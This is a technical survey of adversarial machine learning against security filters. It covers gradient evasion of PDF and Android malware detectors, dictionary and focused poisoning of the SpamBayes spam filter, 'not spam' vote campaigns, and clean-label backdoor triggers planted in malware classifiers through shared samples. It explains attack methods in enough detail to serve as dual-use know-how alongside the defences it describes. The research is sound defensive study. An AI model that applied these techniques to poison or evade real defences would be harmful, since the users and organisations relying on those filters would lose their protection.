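# Adversarial machine learning as a security test of learning-based defences

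## How learning-based defences work and how they can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to defend those systems. Much of the early work concerned security tools such as spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors, which sort inputs into harmful and harmless. Many of these tools are learning-based defences, meaning that they use a decision rule that an algorithm fitted to past examples. Older tools used rules that analysts wrote by hand.

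Anyone testing a learning-based defence needs to find out what an attacker can make it learn or reveal, and how an attacker can confuse it with a specially designed input. Both depend on how the defence learned its rule.

### Training a detector

Training starts with items whose correct labels are known, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. A learning algorithm needs numbers, so the designer chooses features, which are measurable properties of an item, and a procedure that turns each item into a list of feature values. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes three procedures for the text of an email: recording whether each word occurs, comparing how often a word occurs with its frequency in ordinary language, and counting sequences of characters. The choice affects security because a spammer who misspells a telltale word removes it from a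 list of whole words but leaves many of its character sequences intact.

The algorithm then searches rules of a given form for the one that does best on the labelled examples. Usually it minimises the average penalty for wrong answers plus a penalty for complexity. The complexity penalty discourages rules that merely memorise the training set. In most detectors, the resulting rule computes a score g(x) from the feature list x, with higher scores for items that look more malicious, and the detector blocks an item if its score reaches a threshold.

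Many early spam filters used naive Bayes to score messages. The algorithm counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Each word in a message contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and the score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. A word five times as common in spam raises the score by as much as a word five times as common in legitimate mail lowers it.

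A detector produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless item and a false negative, or miss, when it lets a harmful one through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.5% blocks 500 of every 100,000 legitimate messages, which is a lot for an office that depends on email. Researchers therefore often fix a low false-positive rate and measure how much malicious material still gets through.

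### An opponent who adapts

Fitting a rule to old examples only makes sense if new examples resemble them. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the training data and later data come from the same distribution. Ordinary change weakens the assumption, since people write about new things and install new software. Attackers are a worse problem because they change their data in response to the classifier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that learning methods built to cope with drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. Spammers rewrite their mail to exploit the filter's weaknesses, so a high detection rate on last month's spam is poor evidence of how well the filter will detect next month's.

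The programmer Paul Graham observed in *So Far, So Good* that spammers have only two ways to get past a Bayesian spam filter: add more good words or use fewer bad ones. He thought that adding random dictionary words helped spammers little, because such words are about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail, and most have occurred in neither.

At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile mail filter, showed how to choose words that get spam past a filter more often than random ones do. According to the BBC account quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. He then used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which identified the words worth adding. The attacker doesn't need to know how the target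 filter works but does need to know which copies arrived, and a spammer writing to strangers may not have that information.

In the same year, Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs. The adversary incurs a cost for changing a feature and gains when a malicious item passes. Against a naive Bayes filter, its best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that together bring the item's score to the threshold. If that cost exceeds the gain, the adversary leaves the item unchanged, since a spam message too garbled to sell anything is not worth delivering. Dalvi and colleagues also worked out how a classifier should respond to such an adversary, and in their spam experiments the adversary-aware classifier sometimes did far better than the standard one.

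Their model assumed that both players had complete information, including knowledge of the trained filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to reverse-engineer the classifier before evading it. The security of a defence then depends partly on how much an attacker can learn about it.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

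Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three independent axes, giving eight combinations. The first axis is influence. A causative attack alters the training data and so changes the learned rule, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works against the existing rule. The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, while an availability attack gets harmless things blocked, as when a merchant wants a rival shop's customers treated as intruders. The third axis separates targeted attacks, which are aimed at one particular item, from indiscriminate attacks, which can succeed with any item from a broad class.

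The examples all concern a spam filter that counts single words. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the innocuous "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?". Both messages use the same words, so a filter that retrains on the innocuous one as legitimate mail will tend to pass the advertisement later. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign begins. In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer skips this preparation and replaces suspicious words with rarer synonyms.

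*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a more recent scheme that divides the same subject differently. It adds a third goal, privacy, to integrity and availability, and this includes learning confidential details of the model itself. It also lists what an attacker may be able to access: the training data, the model's parameters, the training code, the inputs at the time of use, and the model's answers to queries. Another entry, the label limit, covers attackers who can submit training items but cannot choose the labels. This is a realistic position for anyone who sends files to a company whose own analysts decide what is malware.

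An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to it. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's parameters, and in a black-box attack they can see only its outputs. There are many grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows which features a scanner computes but has never seen the weights. Researchers adopt white-box assumptions, which can look unfair to the defender, because they want to test the worst case and because a defence that works only while its design is secret may stop working without warning. Barreno and colleagues also prefer to overestimate the attacker, as is usual in computer security. However, a successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists without showing that an outsider could find it.

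Four types of attack recur in the cases that follow. In *evasion*, the attacker alters an input so that a trained detector already in use misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example if it still does what the attacker wants.

In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector learns something the attacker wants. The 2008 attack on the SpamBayes filter is an example. Barreno and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Polygraph, a system that learned signatures for malicious network traffic. James Newsome and colleagues showed in 2006 that an attacker could plant the same irrelevant features in every malicious sample the system trained on. The learned signature then required those features, so later attacks could avoid detection by leaving them out.

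A theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li gives a worst-case limit on how much corrupted training data a learner can tolerate. If an attacker has arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples, and β is at least ε/(1 + ε), then in general no learner can be sure of reducing its error rate to ε. For a target error rate of 1%, the threshold is slightly under 1% of the examples. The theorem applies to one formal model of learning, and a given filter may fail at a smaller fraction or tolerate a larger one.

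A *backdoor* is a rule, learned from poisoned training data, that stays inactive until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The attacker usually has to intervene twice, first to plant the pattern in the training data and later to put the trigger into the file that has to get past the defence. *Model extraction* means building a working copy of a model from its outputs to queries. Attackers often use the copy for evasion, searching for adversarial examples on it in private and then trying them on the original. This is called a transfer attack.

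| Attack | What the attacker needs | Place in the scheme of Barreno and colleagues | Goal in the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Some control of training data | Causative; integrity or availability | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor | Control of training data and of a later input | Causative; integrity | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Answers to queries | Exploratory, by probing | Privacy |
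| Evasion | Control of an input | Exploratory; integrity | Integrity |

Poisoning and backdoor attacks alter what a defence learns, extraction attacks obtain information from it, and evasion attacks cause it to misclassify inputs. The 2010 scheme has no separate category for extraction and includes probing only as a way for an exploratory attacker to gather information, which makes sense if the aim is always to get something past the filter. The NIST scheme classifies the leak itself as a violation, even if the attacker never uses the information.

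### Evasion as an optimisation problem

An attacker who wants to evade a detector is looking for a permitted change that brings the score of a malicious item below the threshold. Write x⁰ for the features of the original item, x for those of the altered one, and d for a measure of how far apart the two are. The problem is then

$$\min_{x}\; g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^{0})\le d_{\max}$$

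where d_max is the attacker's budget for changes. The attack succeeds if the lowest score within the budget is under the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round, asking for the cheapest change that gets the item across.

A made-up detector with three features shows how this works. Features a and b count things that are common in malware, and c counts something common in harmless files. The detector computes the score 3a + 2b − c and blocks any file that scores 2 or more. A malicious file with a = b = 1 and c = 0 scores 5. Removing a would lower the score to 2, which is still blocked, and removing both a and b might stop the file from working. The attacker can avoid that risk by adding four units of c instead, which lowers the score to 1, so the detector lets the file through with its malicious parts unchanged.

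The gradient lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score rises as that feature rises. In this example it is (3, 2, −1), so reducing a lowers the score fastest, followed by reducing b and then increasing c. The attacker chooses the most effective change that the file allows, which is increasing c if a and b must stay as they are. The outcome depends on the permitted changes as much as on the weights. If the designer had ignored any c beyond three units, the lowest reachable score would have been 2 and this file would have stayed blocked.

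An attacker who can see scores but not weights can recover this detector's weights in four queries, one for a starting file and one with each of the three features raised by a unit. This is a small example of model extraction. A tool that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" reveals less per query, but it can be attacked too. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

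Realistic detectors often have curved score functions, whose gradient differs from point to point, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again, returning to the nearest permitted point whenever a step exceeds the budget. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, work dating from 2013) applied this procedure to malicious PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that mark the kinds of object inside a PDF. They were trained on half of a set of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and tested on the other half. The attack could add keywords but not remove them, because the format allows new objects to be appended, while removing an object tends to corrupt the file.

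At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a linear support vector machine (which, like the toy detector, adds up weighted features) almost always failed after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attacker added the most useful keyword until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next.

Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' score, where the gradient is close to zero and the descent stops. The attack began to succeed when they added a term to the objective that pulled the altered file towards regions where harmless files are common, so the apparent robustness had come at least partly from a weak search. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with first showing that non-linear malware detectors can fail at test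 time, contrary to an earlier report.

Keeping the trained model secret gave the defender little protection. An attacker who knew the features and the type of model, but had to train a substitute on 100 samples labelled by the target, did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge when both used the plain descent. The size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial scanner, because the collection of files was small and the attacker had a fair amount of help.

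A score just under the threshold is enough to evade detection, but Biggio and colleagues argue that an attacker should push the score as low as possible, because a designer can stop a barely successful attack by lowering the threshold slightly. The toy file that scores 1 would be caught if the tool blocked at 1 or more. With eight units of c, the file scores −3, and a designer who lowered the threshold that far would probably block many harmless files as well.

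Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently arrived at the same mathematics through image classification. They found that tiny changes to a picture could make a deep neural network misclassify it, and they coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a much quicker method, the fast gradient sign method. It changes every pixel in a single step by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. On the toy detector, a step of size s lowers a and b by s and raises c by s, so the score falls by 6s. In an image with many thousands of pixels, the small contributions from each pixel can add up to a large fall in the score, although no single pixel changes noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed adding such examples to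 the training set with their correct labels, which is the starting point of adversarial training.

### Feature space and problem space

An image is still an image after a pixel is darkened slightly, but an executable file cannot contain half a function call. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which holds the lists of numbers that a model receives, from the problem space, which holds the real files or messages. A feature mapping converts each file or message into its list of numbers. For software, this mapping generally cannot be reversed, because many different programs can share one list and some lists match no program. A gradient attack may therefore produce a list that matches no working file.

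In the toy detector, let c count calls to some harmless library. To raise c by four, the attacker must write four calls into the program, with valid arguments, and import the library. Suppose the import also adds one unit of b. The file now has a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, and it scores 3, so the tool still blocks it. The attacker needs two more calls to bring the score down to 1. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended additions side-effect features. These features can move the score either way, and for real software the attacker usually cannot compute them in advance.

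Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions on an attack in the problem space, and earlier attacks on malware detectors show how each can bite.

- The attacker must have the transformations available, which may include adding code but not removing it.
- The altered program must preserve the behaviour that matters. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice this means passing a set of tests. One earlier attack on Android detectors produced many apps that failed, perhaps because its changes altered what the programs did.
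- The result must look plausible to a human analyst who opens it.
- The change must survive ordinary processing that has nothing to do with machine learning. An attack that only declares extra permissions in an Android app's manifest comes undone if the defender first strips out permissions that the app never uses.

Two theorems relate attacks in feature space to attacks on real files. The first says that an attack on real files can exist only if one exists in feature space, provided the constraints describe real files correctly. The second says that a feature-space attack guarantees one on real files if the attacker has transformations that can produce every permitted list of feature values exactly. This condition is nearly met for images but usually not for software. Proving that no feature-space attack exists would therefore rule out attacks on real files too, but finding one does not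 show that anyone can build the malware. Much published work goes no further than finding a feature-space attack. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, of which roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those considered only feature space.

Attackers can work without gradients by mutating a file at random, keeping the changes that lower its score and repeating. Some use even simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. The sample covers one product and excludes every page that the detector passed with confidence, so it cannot show how often attackers succeed with more sophisticated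 methods. It does suggest that a test limited to gradient attacks would miss some of the attacks used in practice.

Pierazzi and colleagues also built an attack to meet their own conditions. It targeted DREBIN, an Android malware detector that computes a linear score from features recording whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses or components. The attack cuts working slices of code out of harmless apps, along with the statements that set up their parameters, and transplants them into a malicious app. It only adds code, to avoid disturbing the malicious function. With white-box knowledge and a collection of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened variant that spreads the weight over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Producing one evasive app took a few minutes on average.

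## How a spam filter was taught to reject legitimate mail (SpamBayes, 2008)

The attacks on PDF and Android detectors changed the files but not the rules the detectors had learned. An attacker can also change a spam filter's rules, because the filter keeps learning after it is installed and much of the mail it learns from comes from spammers. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that a spammer could use this to make SpamBayes, a popular filter, reject legitimate mail.

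The researchers chose to attack SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads, partly because it relies on learning alone. The same algorithm is used in BogoFilter, in the spam filter of Mozilla's Thunderbird mail program, and in the learning component of SpamAssassin. SpamAssassin also uses hand-written rules, which may weaken an attack.

Filter makers disagreed about whether poisoning worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that companies selling other kinds of filter said it did, while makers of Bayesian filters said it hardly mattered. His review includes a 2004 experiment in which Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test sets. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

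Graham-Cumming also tried his own attack, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, which diluted the statistics for genuine spam words. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable", although Nelson and colleagues needed only about a hundred messages for their attack.

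### From word counts to a verdict

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are words, parts of web addresses, header elements and other strings of characters. It records whether a token occurs in a message but not how often. For each token w in the training mail it computes a raw score

$$P(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

where N_S is the number of spam messages, N_S(w) is the number of those that contain w, and N_H and N_H(w) are the same counts for legitimate mail, or "ham". A token that occurs in 3% of spam and 3% of ham scores 0.5, whatever the proportion of spam in the training set.

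Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens. A word that has occurred in one spam message and no ham gets a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score towards a neutral value:

$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,P(w)}{s+N(w)}$$

Here N(w) is the number of training messages containing w, x is the score the filter assumes without any evidence, and s is the weight it gives to that assumption. The defaults are x = 0.5 and s = 1, so the word from the single spam message gets 0.75. The lead author's dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), points out that this smoothing also blocks a simple evasion. The filter in effect multiplies token scores, so without smoothing a spammer could have cancelled all the other evidence by adding one word that had occurred only in ham and therefore scored 0.

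To judge a new message, SpamBayes keeps at most 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for pooling independent tests:

$$S=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\ln f(w)\Big),\qquad H=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\ln\big(1-f(w)\big)\Big),\qquad I=\frac{1+S-H}{2}$$

The sums run over the n tokens kept, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If the token scores were independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, S would be the chance of getting a product at least as low as the observed one. S is therefore close to 0 when the scores are too low to be a coincidence, as they are for most legitimate mail. Likewise, H is close to 0 when the scores are too high to be a coincidence. The message score I is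 near 1 for spam and near 0 for ham. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

If a message has only two tokens and both score 0.9, I is 0.96 and the message is classified as spam. If both score 0.05, I is 0.01 and the message is ham. If one scores 0.9 and the other 0.05, I is 0.43 and the message is "unsure" because the evidence conflicts.

A mail program can put messages marked unsure in a separate folder, which the user then has to search for legitimate mail, or leave them in the inbox, where the user sees more spam. Nelson and colleagues consider a legitimate message marked unsure nearly as bad as one marked spam.

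### How far a few messages can move a score

A word that occurs in 2 of 1,000 spam messages and 50 of 1,000 legitimate ones has a raw score of 0.002/(0.002 + 0.05), or about 0.04, so the filter treats it as strong evidence of legitimate mail. If an attacker sends 20 messages containing the word and the filter learns from them as spam, the word has occurred in 22 of 1,020 spam messages, and its raw score rises to 0.0216/(0.0216 + 0.05), or about 0.30. After 100 attack messages, it has occurred in 102 of 1,100 spam messages and its score is about 0.65, which makes it weak evidence of spam even though the user's legitimate mail hasn't changed.

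Smoothing makes little difference to this word, because more than 50 messages stand behind its score. Rarer words move much further, as the smoothed scores show:

| Where the word occurred before the attack | No attack | 20 attack messages | 100 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 spam and 50 legitimate messages | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 1 legitimate message | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Nowhere | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

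Personal names, product names and unusual misspellings tend to be rare in this sense. Nelson traces the weakness to two assumptions in the algorithm: it estimates each token's score from that token alone, and only the tokens in a message affect how it is classified. The filter therefore has little data on rare tokens, and an attacker can easily supply more.

### Why correct labels do not help

Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker with modest powers, who could write anything in the body of an email but couldn't choose its headers. Every attack message entered the training set as spam. They also assumed that the victim, either one person or an organisation with a shared filter, retrained SpamBayes periodically, perhaps every week, to keep up with changes in the mail.

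The attacker doesn't need to influence the labels because the attack works when its messages are correctly labelled as spam. An attack message is unsolicited mail from a stranger, and it may also carry an ordinary advertisement. A user who sorts the training mail by hand will put it with the spam. A user who trains on everything received will include it, and one who trains only on the filter's mistakes will include it if it reaches the inbox. In each case, SpamBayes learns that every word in the message is slightly more typical of spam.

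Both attacks in the paper follow from the way the scores combine. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of every later message that contains it. The attacker therefore gains by including more words, and the best selection depends on how much they know about the victim's future mail. (The 150-token limit creates exceptions, so Nelson's dissertation claims optimality only for a slightly simplified version of the problem.)

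### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows only the victim's language can send emails that contain the whole dictionary. After training on a few of these emails, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. The user may then switch the filter off or keep searching the spam folder for lost messages, and will see the spammer's advertisements either way.

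In 2002 Paul Graham had given a reason to think that personal filters were safe from spammers who add innocent words. According to Graham-Cumming's account, the most innocent words are the names of a recipient's friends and terms from their work, which differ for every recipient and which spammers can't find out. Graham was thinking of spammers who want their own messages delivered. The dictionary attack includes so many words that the attacker doesn't need to know which ones matter to the victim.

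Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails that the Text Retrieval Conference assembled in 2005. The collection combines real mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. SpamBayes learned from 10,000 messages, half of them spam, in the main experiment and from 2,000 in a smaller one. The researchers split the data into ten parts, trained the filter on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The attack messages made up between 0.1% and 10% of the training mail.

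The researchers compared attacks built from two word lists with an idealised attack that included every possible token. One list was the 98,568-word English dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker. The other held the 90,000 most frequent words in a large sample of Usenet discussion posts, including slang and common misspellings. About 61,000 words were on both lists.

With the Usenet word list, 101 attack messages (1% of the training mail) made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The Aspell list did less harm because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails. The idealised attack soon made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam. Accuracy on actual spam barely changed, since raising the spam scores of ordinary words doesn't make spam look legitimate.

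The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages were enormous. At 2% of the training mail, the 204 Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. Anyone who looked at message sizes would have noticed them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that an attacker could adapt the messages to evade such checks. Nelson's dissertation gives some support for that, since a list of only 25,000 Usenet words also made the filter unusable at 1%, though an email of 25,000 words is still far longer than an ordinary one.

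### The focused attack

Sometimes the attacker wants to block one particular message. In the paper's example, a contractor wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. These messages can be short, and the filter still works normally for other mail, so the customer has little reason to suspect anything.

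Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy applied the same idea to single words on its blog. It suggested that someone could have poisoned "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11*, and noted that the attack would work less well on words already common in the user's legitimate mail. The table above shows the same pattern.

Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and started from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated imperfect knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages (6% of the inbox, although the paper gives 16%), an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox about 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages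 and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets. These percentages are rough because the sample had only 20 targets.

The attack can work even if the attacker guesses only some of the words in the target message, because the spam scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly as the amount of spam grows. For instance, if a word occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 50 of 1,000 legitimate ones, adding 300 attack messages without that word lowers its score only from 0.80 to 0.75.

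In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz later tried much the same attack on BogoFilter, to suppress mail from Helios, an online voting system that emails voters the passwords they need to vote. Their attack messages were only 115 words long, the average length of a genuine Helios email, and alternated words from Helios templates with words typical of spam. They trained BogoFilter on the Enron collection, then fed it the attack messages one at a time, checking after each one how it classified 12 genuine Helios emails from four fictional elections.

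In some cases, fewer than 50 attack messages pushed a genuine email past BogoFilter's strict spam threshold of 99%, even when the filter had been trained on the full collection. A focused attack can therefore work without giant messages. This result assumes that the victim marks every attack message as spam, but an optional BogoFilter feature that trains the filter on its own classifications can remove the need for the victim's help.

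### Two defences and what they missed

Nelson and colleagues' more successful defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which estimates how much a message would harm the filter before the filter is trained on it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, and compares their mistakes on the 50. The defender does this for five random draws and discards the new message if the average harm is too great.

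RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the validation set, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. That is still a large reduction for a harmless message, probably because the training sets were so small that one extra message made up almost 5% of the data. An attacker might stay under the limit by spreading the dictionary over more, shorter messages, which the experiment didn't test. The defence also takes extra computing time because the defender has to train several small filters for every candidate message.

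RONI failed against the focused attack. It can detect dictionary messages because they worsen the filter's classification of mail the defender already has, and this shows up in the validation set. A focused message targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, such as a bid due next week, so it looks like any other spam unless the validation set contains something similar to the target.

The other defence moved the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when both exceed the old thresholds. The defender trains a filter on half the mail, scores the other half and sets new thresholds that separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

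With the new limits, SpamBayes never marked legitimate mail as spam in the dictionary experiments, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the mail, so the user would have had to sort out the spam by hand. Nelson and colleagues tried this defence only against dictionary attacks. It would probably do little against a focused attack, which raises the score of one message relative to all the others, because shifting the limits for all messages cannot correct that difference.

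### Reaction on the SpamBayes list

As early as September 2002, a contributor asked on the project's mailing list how well the filter would hold up if spammers knew exactly how it worked. Peters (2002), in *To think like a spammer*, answered for the developers that this was "very much worth testing" and invited the contributor to make up some spam and try it, because the project had more ideas than people.

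The response to the 2008 paper was brief. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) posted its abstract to the list and wrote that the attack was very similar to the one in the 2004 report, which he had co-written. He hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He wondered how big the messages had to be, suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message, and thought RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Eight days later, Van Gasse (2008) replied in the thread that he already did something like RONI by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

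Mason's limit would have been easy to implement and fairly effective against the dictionary attack. If SpamBayes learned from at most 1,000 tokens per message, an attacker would need 99 messages to cover the Aspell dictionary once. The limit would not help against a focused attack with messages of ordinary length, such as the 115-word ones aimed at Helios.

His remark that spammers weren't using these attacks is harder to assess, since a poisoning message looks like any other odd spam. Nelson's dissertation reproduces four real emails that he found suspiciously similar to dictionary or focused attacks. None advertised anything, and three consisted largely of rare words. Their senders may have had some other purpose, and four emails are weak evidence of how common the practice was.

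### Poisoning large mail services

In the campaigns that researchers have documented against large mail services, spammers instead tried to get their own mail accepted by supplying false labels. Web mail services let users move a message out of the spam folder by pressing "not spam", and a provider that learns from these reports lets anyone with an account label training data.

The 2008 paper had ruled out attackers who could get the filter to learn from their messages as legitimate mail, but Nelson later tested this "pseudospam attack" on SpamBayes. The victim saw almost 90% of the target spam, although the attacker controlled less than 10% of the training data.

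*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) found spammers doing something similar at a large web mail provider. The spammers used bots to control compromised accounts and had those accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the provider would take longer to block the machines sending it. In four months of voting data, a method that grouped accounts by their behaviour identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. In *Beware the TINS Army* (short for "this is not spam"), the email consultant laura (2010) describes a client that sent commercial mail and thought organised "not spam" clicks would solve its delivery problems.

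Bursztein (2018), of Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say how much any of them affected the filter, so they are evidence that spammers attempt poisoning on a large scale, but not that it works against Gmail.

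Bursztein advises providers to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples it accepts from each user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. Before releasing a newly trained filter, it can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and look for unexpected differences. It can also require the new version to classify a fixed, carefully checked set of messages correctly. In 2018, he described Gmail's filter as a combination of a linear classifier, a neural network, a system that tracks senders' reputations and some undisclosed methods. An attacker who skewed one component would still have had to get past the others.

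Limits on each account encourage attackers to get more accounts. When another mail administrator proposed acting on a complaint only after a second one about the same source, Ramasubramanian (2009) replied in *Yahoo and their mail filters* that spammers who spread their activity widely would game any such rule. Bursztein likewise blames rate limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses. The 1.1 million suspect accounts give an idea of how many identities an attacker might have, so a provider also needs to judge whether a report is genuine before learning from it.

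A personal filter avoids the problem of strangers' votes and may also be more accurate. Peters (2003), in *OT*, reported that one SpamBayes classifier for a diverse group of users performed much worse than one for a single focused mailing list. But a personal filter still learns from the spam it receives, which is all the dictionary and focused attacks require.

A shared filter may also be open to the focused attack. Jonker and colleagues point out that an attacker could open an account with a popular mail service, send the poisoned messages to it and mark them all as spam, without writing to any voter. They did not test this on Gmail because real organisations hold elections with Helios, and the experiment might have sent other people's voting passwords to the spam folder. Limiting each account's influence would make the attack harder. Comparing the old and new filters might not reveal the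 attack, since the verdicts would change for only one narrow kind of email. To work around the learned rule, Jonker and colleagues suggest that voters add the election's address to a list of senders the filter must always accept, and that officials text voters that their passwords are on the way.

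## Planting a hidden trigger in a malware classifier through shared samples

The attacks on SpamBayes worked even though the victim correctly labelled every attack message as spam. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, applied the same idea to malware scanners, using harmless files in place of spam. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a chosen combination of properties, the trigger, to some harmless programs and gets a security company to train its classifier on them. The classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign of safety, so it later lets through malware with the same trigger.

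### Training on files from strangers

Severi and colleagues, two of them then at the security company FireEye, write that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good malware classifier. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and the output of different compilers. Companies therefore often get files from shared services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file and a pool of antivirus engines scans it. The engines' results determine the file's label.

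An attacker can submit files to a sample-sharing service but can't control the independent engines that label them. Severi and colleagues therefore studied *clean-label* attacks, in which every poisoned file keeps its true label. The attacker alters harmless programs, the engines correctly label them harmless, and a company downloads them to train its classifier. The researchers tested this on public datasets with models they had trained themselves, so they did not show that any company's product was vulnerable.

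Correct labels make the poisoned files hard to find. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a hateful tweet that an attacker has labelled as harmless, an error that anyone inspecting the data might notice. A harmless program with a trigger is correctly labelled, so an analyst could reverse-engineer it and still agree with the label.

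### Choosing the trigger

A trigger is a set of features, each with a fixed value, such as a particular linker version and a particular number of writable sections. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's individual decisions, to find features that strongly influence the classifier. SHAP assigns each of a file's features a share of the difference between the file's score and the average score, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

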